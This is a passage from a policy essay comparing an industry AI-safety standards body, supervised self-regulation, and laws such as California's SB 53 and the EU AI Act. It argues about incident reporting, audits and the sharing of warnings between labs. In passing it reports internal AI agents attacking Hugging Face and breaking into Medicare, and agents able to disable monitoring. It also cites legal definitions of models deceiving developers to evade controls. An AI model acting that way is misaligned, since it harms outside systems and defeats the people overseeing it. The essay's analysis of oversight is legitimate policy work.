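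By December 5, 2026, the companies had made no known announcement of a launch, though they still had time to meet the later of their two target dates. They had meanwhile signed another set of promises, which is much easier than founding a body that can punish them. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reported on December 4 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were among the companies that had agreed to ten principles for responsible development.

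### The case for a government supervisor

Thomas's main argument is that binding rules would remove the penalty for being careful, which was the problem in the earlier game, where two labs promised to delay. Congress would have to require companies above some size or spending threshold to become members.

Thomas imagines a lab whose new model scores above a set limit on a test of biological risk. The SRO's rules require more safety tests before release. If the lab releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend it and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the SRO does nothing, the government agency can go to court itself. The Standards Authority, as reported, has no such agency to step in, so nobody else could enforce its rules if its staff hesitated to confront a founding company.

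A legal mandate would also reduce the antitrust risk of a rule that makes competitors hold back models until they pass a test.

It is less clear who the supervisor should be. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to SROs, but it has no particular expertise in AI. Thomas wants a new agency but, posting as Mark on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledged that many governance details were still unspecified. Another Lawfare article proposes building an agency around CAISI, within the Commerce Department, and warns that any supervisor's attitude will depend on which party is in power. Under an administration that opposes regulation, even a well-designed supervisor might approve weak rules.

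California's SB-813, a bill that was pending in April, would give AI companies some protection from liability if they let licensed private organisations verify them. This might attract companies that fear lawsuits, but Thomas objects that participation would still be voluntary. A company could stay out if it valued a quick release more than the protection.

### Doubts about self-policing

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation wasn't enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the idea of labs policing themselves, according to Stan. Their doubts apply much more strongly to the private plan than to Hassabis's original one, which included federal oversight and a path to compulsory tests.

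Conflicts of interest at credit rating agencies contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider this the closest analogy to labs funding their own evaluators. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment, but would allow only neutral sources to fund the work of defining "safe".

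Nguyen and colleagues also want labs to commit money and model access together for several years, so that a lab can't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. The three companies could put this in a contract without waiting for Congress. If they don't, that would suggest they don't want the body to be very independent.

The access should include models that a lab uses only internally. During OpenAI's own tests, its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a check shortly before release can't prevent accidents that happen earlier. But a body with access to every lab's unreleased models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, so it would need excellent security before it opened.

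### Who gets to write the rules

Smaller companies worry that the largest labs would write rules to suit themselves. Two days before OpenAI confirmed the talks, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he did not object to guardrails and that the dispute was over who writes them.

An industry body can favour its founders by being too easy on them, which is the usual complaint about FINRA, or by adopting rules that are harder for their competitors to follow. Hassabis's proposal contains an innocent example of the second. It expects labs to help fix serious flaws found after release. Google can do this by updating Gemini, but open-weight developers can't fix copies that are already out. A strict version of the rule would therefore effectively ban open-weight frontier models. There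 may be a good safety argument for such a ban at some level of danger, but three companies that sell closed models shouldn't make that decision.

According to 李, the planners expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, which would spare them the cost for now. But if their models later crossed the threshold, they might have to follow standards their competitors had already written. Hassabis would have given open-source representatives seats on the board. The reports on the private plan don't cover whether those representatives would still get seats.

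Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build, so compliance costs wouldn't keep out many competitors, and that a public comment process would let newcomers challenge unfair rules. The first point is reasonable for financial costs, particularly if weaker models are exempt, but it doesn't help an open-weight developer facing a rule it couldn't satisfy at any price. Public comment would protect newcomers only if a supervisor had to consider the comments, and the private plan has no such supervisor.

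Thomas would give every member a seat on the board and add independent directors. With a dozen members, an independent majority would require at least 13 outsiders and a board of 25. A smaller board on which some companies shared seats might work better, but those companies would have more reason to complain.

### Speed and expertise

The best argument for starting with an industry body is that it could begin before Congress agrees on anything. It could also pay market salaries, which matters because the labs already employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models. CAISI has had trouble even keeping a director; Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months.

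The advantage in speed is smaller than it sounds. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already in talks before Amodei publicly called for coordination on September 12, and nearly three months later they had not announced a launch. Still, that pace is faster than most legislation, and a private body could spend its first year finding out which tests work.

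The advantage in expertise is real, but the best-qualified staff would often come from the labs they were examining and might hope to return. Nguyen and colleagues propose conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers for evaluators, so that people don't use the job as a step towards working at a lab. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more sceptical about the whole project. According to 李, that person told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations mainly to answer concerns about risk.

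### What a standards body would strengthen

An industry body would help with some of the five steps between one lab's discovery and the public's protection, but it would need legal backing for others.

| Step | Without legal backing | With legal backing |
|---|---|---|
| **Find** | Better common tests for labs that take part | Every frontier model has to take them |
| **Disclose** | Clear rules on what to report, but a lab can keep quiet | The body can punish a lab for hiding a serious incident |
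| **Pass on** | Little change unless the body also warns other labs | The same, though it would receive more reports to pass on |
| **Adopt** | Mostly peer pressure | Fines, or suspension of the model |
| **Check** | Qualified auditors, whom a lab can refuse or dismiss | Examiners whom a lab has to admit |

The reported plans include rules for incident reports, but a report to the Standards Authority doesn't help another lab with the same flaw unless the Authority passes the information on. The Authority would also need a duty to warn the labs at risk.

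In the earlier example, each step succeeded 80% of the time and the whole chain succeeded 33% of the time. Suppose a voluntary body raised finding and checking to 90%. The chain would then succeed about 41% of the time. If legal powers also raised disclosure and adoption to 90%, it would succeed about 52% of the time. But if labs' fear of fines cut disclosure to 60% instead, the chain would succeed only 35% of the time, less often than with the voluntary body alone.

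NASA, rather than the FAA, collects pilots' reports of near-misses because pilots fear the FAA would punish them. Thomas's plan would create the same problem for AI by turning the Frontier Model Forum into the SRO, because the organisation that now receives labs' confidential warnings could then also fine them. It would be safer to leave the Forum as a channel for warnings and near-misses and give a separate body the power to punish.

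## What laws and outside audits add

As of December 2026, two sets of rules written for frontier AI are in force, one in the European Union and one in California. New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, and Australia has announced obligations but hasn't published a bill. All of them require labs to give a government information they could otherwise keep private, but none is known to require a lab to warn another lab.

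### The rules in outline

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies most of its requirements to companies above both the computing and revenue thresholds given earlier. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, they must send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These confidential summaries are useful because internal use can cause harm, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests.

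*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November that New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

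The EU's AI Act covers more models, because its threshold is ten times lower, and it applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. Companies covered by the Act have to test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to do this. Signing it is optional, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. For a lab with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

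Australia's plans followed the Medicare break-in. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) lists six obligations that the government announced on November 10. Labs would have to keep their models secure, manage serious risks, submit to independent evaluation, notify the government quickly of significant incidents, publish a safety framework, and update their practices as standards change. The government expects to legislate in early 2027 and to create a regulator that can impose penalties, but hasn't said how large they will be.

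### What a lab has to report

In the earlier example, a user gets help with a biological weapon by spreading the request over ten conversations. A lab that finds this flaw doesn't have to report it to California unless somebody uses it to cause a disaster. SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

- Somebody steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this kills or injures someone.
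- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example through a weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures someone.
- A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

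Most of what labs would want to tell each other falls outside this definition. Suppose labs voluntarily disclose 80 of every 100 serious flaws they find, and five of the 100, including one they did not disclose, lead to a reportable incident. Perfect compliance with the law would raise the number disclosed only from 80 to 81.

The Medicare break-in probably wouldn't have counted either, since it injured nobody and there is no public sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. OpenAI had logged the break-in by August 12. If it had been reportable, the deadline would have been August 27 at the latest under California's rule and August 15 under New York's. OpenAI wrote to the Australian agency on September 10. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to being reportable, because OpenAI has disclosed that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. But lawyers could argue about whether that was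 deception and how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe.

The European code is broader. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, whether or not anyone is hurt.

SB 53 also bars labs from punishing some employees for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large labs have to run an anonymous internal channel for these reports, give the employee monthly updates, and show the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could help in a case like OpenAI's, in which employees reportedly warned executives months before the attack, without success.

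However, late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The final text covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. "Illusion" overstates this, but the new section also doesn't cover people who go to a newspaper, which is how the public learned about several of the 2026 incidents.

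### Who sees the reports

California's incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Under SB 53, the Office or the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The list doesn't include other labs or the owners of the systems that a model broke into.

The public can't obtain the reports through a records request. From 2027, the Office will send the Legislature and the Governor an annual summary that omits companies' names and anything that would endanger trade secrets or security. A rival lab that read the summary might learn, for example, that three models had deceived their developers, but probably not how, and the information might be a year old. The EU's Act also requires officials to protect confidential information that companies give them, so a report to the AI Office doesn't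 automatically reach other labs.

It makes sense to keep a working jailbreak secret, but officials who learn of a flaw that other companies' models probably share should be able to tell those companies. Under current laws, a lab could report a flaw promptly and fully to every government that asks, and a competitor could still release a model with the same flaw a week later.

### From promise to duty

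California law now requires large AI labs to follow their own safety frameworks. In 2023, a company that ignored its own policy risked only embarrassment. But each company still writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53's penalty for breaking the framework gives cautious companies a reason to keep the framework's promises vague. A company can put its other promises in a separate voluntary document, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The state would still have some legal power over that document, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a lab manages catastrophic risk.

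SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", which is the closest the law comes to making a lab adopt a rival's safeguard. One vague paragraph might satisfy that requirement today. A lab would find it harder to stay vague if the Frontier Model Forum or the planned Standards Authority published a specific practice and an auditor asked why the lab hadn't adopted it.

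The fines are small for companies of this size. The hypothetical lab in the last section gained $300 million by releasing a model a month early. Even if the state caught every such case, a $1 million fine would take away only a third of one percent of that gain.

### Trust and verification

SB 53 requires a lab to describe how it uses third parties to assess its risks and safeguards, but it doesn't require an outside audit. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises two laws about auditors that California has passed since. SB 813, the bill that Thomas criticised, lets labs hire state-approved verifiers. If somebody later sues the lab, the audit is relevant to its liability but doesn't decide the case. From 2029, AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. Neither law requires a lab to hire an auditor.

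The European code requires outside evaluators in most cases, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find qualified evaluators. In the United States, the most immediate pressure comes from the White House. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has set a deadline of December 31 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. The deadline makes the September accord's promise easier to check, but the accord isn't legally binding, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline.

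*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November study for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the thinking behind California's approach. Governments face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to avoid this dilemma by generating evidence. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, while government bodies check what the companies say.

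SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services has to review the incident reports it receives, but the law gives it no explicit power to enter a lab, test a model or read a company's logs. Ziosi and 12 co-authors acknowledge much of this. They say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They consider the law a first step and hope its results will inform federal policy.

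Their study also describes several practical choices as unsettled, including which companies the rules should cover, how much detail a framework needs, and how officials should sort the incident reports. These choices could matter more than the main duties. For example, if the state accepted a ten-page framework without numerical thresholds, it would be hard to prove that a company had broken it.

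### Subpoenas under older law

Governments can also force labs to hand over information without an AI-specific law. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The agency was using its long-standing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices.

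Investigators can subpoena internal records that no lab would volunteer, as California's investigation of OpenAI reportedly showed. But investigations usually begin after something has gone wrong, and their findings may stay secret for months. Laws against deception also have an awkward side effect, because they are harder to use against a company that promised nothing than against one that broke specific promises.

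### Why a lab head wants a law

Even Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who believes strongly in voluntary influence, says it isn't enough. He calls his theory the "Race to the Top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how it works in hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

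This is plausible for practices that recruits, customers or journalists can see and like, but only if the other companies care what those people think. Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading lab, whose lead also speeds up the whole field.

In his September essay, Amodei argued that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and that safety work needed time to keep up. He proposed coordination with China and export controls on chips, in addition to the outside evaluators and joint limits on pace described earlier.

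The November essay outlines a law with five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

- **Risk assessments** whenever a lab begins training a frontier model or starts using one internally, and compulsory disclosure of serious incidents.
- **Mandatory testing** by the government or organisations that it licenses, with a government power to block dangerous models, including those in training or internal use.
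- **Embedded evaluators** with roughly the access that employees have.
- **A speed limit** on AI that improves AI without human involvement.
- **A limit on the pace** of progress across the whole industry.

Amodei wants a law because, even if most companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. The earlier example of seven labs illustrates this with numbers.

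The essay also roughly shows how far a lab will go alone. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research that would improve future models. Amodei suggests that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build the next one. The two rules don't cover exactly the same models, but the difference is what one would expect if waiting hurts a company more when its competitors don't have to wait. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

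Critics doubt his motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on everyone's pace would suit Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would control the rules meant to restrain it.

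Anthropic's lobbying gives the critics some support. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block such a release. He may have changed his mind, or the draft may have contained what the company thought could pass. Either way, the next bill Anthropic gives lawmakers will be better evidence of what it supports than Amodei's essay is.

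### Three bills in Congress

Three serious federal proposals existed in early December, and none is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues describe the differences:

- The **FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive. In its first version, which two Republicans introduced in July with Democratic support, it would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The version that the Democrat Lori Trahan has since revised leaves stronger state laws in place, but sets no binding federal safety standards.
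- The **MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.
- The **SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

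The power to block a model's release would do the most to get labs to adopt shared safety practices. A lab that has ignored a rival's warning for months might act on it quickly if it had to do so before releasing its next model.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed. If he is right, a federal AI law would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override the veto, so state and European law will probably remain the main external controls for some time.

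### Expertise, speed and reach

Regulators have few people who understand frontier models, and the labs pay much better. The Carnegie study shows how small the pool is. Since working on it, one author has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Demand for auditors is also growing. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

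This is a good reason to start with modest duties, and to make the labs pay for audits without letting them choose the auditor. But some useful checks don't need much expertise. For example, an inspector with ordinary technical training could ask a lab which of its monitors are running, and ask for proof. The monitor that OpenAI says would have caught the Hugging Face attack early wasn't running at the time.

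Rules also go out of date. AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53 follows this approach. Companies update their own frameworks, and each year a state department will recommend changes to the law's main definitions of frontier models and developers.

But the list of reportable incidents is already out of date. Legislators wrote it to cover deaths and billion-dollar losses, and a year later the most important incidents were break-ins that injured nobody. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend improvements within two months, including wider incident reporting and mandatory independent verification. Moses points out that new California laws usually take effect the following January, and that a faster change needs a two-thirds vote or another special procedure. Letting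 an official expand the list by regulation would help, though companies would be less certain about what they have to report.

The objection that state law reaches few foreign developers is harder to answer. California's Attorney General can do little to a Chinese company with no office or assets in the state. A model distilled from a stronger one may also take far less computing power to train than the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. EU law reaches further, but regulators can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Governments may have to deal with each other directly, and Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China.

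Still, a law can be useful without covering every lab. The company whose agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, is headquartered in San Francisco. The federal government is a more immediate threat to the state laws, because SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and a Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws.

### Will labs write less down?

Compulsory reporting could make labs more secretive. A lab that must report what it finds has a reason to search less thoroughly, or to describe an escape from a test environment as a routine fault. The Frontier Model Forum also worries, as described earlier, that reporting duties will make labs share less with each other.

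SB 53 avoids part of this problem because its 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a lab discovers a critical incident, whether or not it tells anyone else, so warning a rival doesn't create a new duty. The law's narrow definition of a critical incident, though a weakness in other ways, also leaves near-misses to voluntary channels. But the law gives labs no immunity for what they report. The Office of Emergency Services can pass a report to "appropriate state agencies", which presumably include the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for penalties. By contrast, the FAA agreed to limit its punishments for pilots who report to NASA's scheme.

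The objection also assumes that labs disclose plenty voluntarily, which OpenAI did not do if California's complaint is accurate. Auditors who sample the raw logs and employees with legal protection would both make it harder to hide incidents by calling them something else.

### Law as a protection for sharing

The table compares the three arrangements at each step. The middle column is for an industry body without legal backing, like the one Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning.

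| | Voluntary sharing | Industry body | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Find** | Labs share test methods, and each decides what to test | Common tests for labs that take part | The EU requires testing; California makes large labs follow their own plans |
| **Disclose** | Each lab decides | Agreed rules, but a lab can keep quiet | Compulsory reports of the worst incidents; subpoenas |
| **Pass on** | Quick and confidential, but only among members | Possible, if the body has a duty to warn labs | Reports go to governments, with no known duty to tell other labs |
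| **Adopt** | Each lab decides | Peer pressure | Fines for breaking one's own framework; federal bills would add a power to block models |
| **Check** | None made public | Qualified auditors, whom a lab can refuse | Outside evaluation under the EU code; annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |

Law can replace voluntary agreement where the labs need restraint, because labs that have to wait don't need a pact.

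Law would do more to spread warnings by protecting voluntary exchange than by routing them through an emergency office, because labs can send each other technical details faster than an office could interpret and forward them. Besides the narrow antitrust exemption discussed earlier, legislators could offer a safe harbour, a legal promise not to punish a lab for a near-miss that it reports promptly and fixes. As with pilots, this shouldn't cover crimes, serious harm, or companies that repeat the same mistake.

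California could also add "affected developers" to the list of those who may receive information from incident reports, with the reporting company's name and trade secrets removed. Amodei's November outline would send sensitive details to evaluators and regulators but doesn't mention other labs either.

A law could strengthen the exchange without forcing anyone to reveal a secret. It could require every frontier lab, including those outside the Forum, to name a person who receives safety warnings and to answer each serious one within, say, ten days. The answer would have to state whether the lab's own model has the flaw and what the lab has done about it. Regulators could enforce this duty fairly easily, because the lab that sent the warning would know whether it got an answer.
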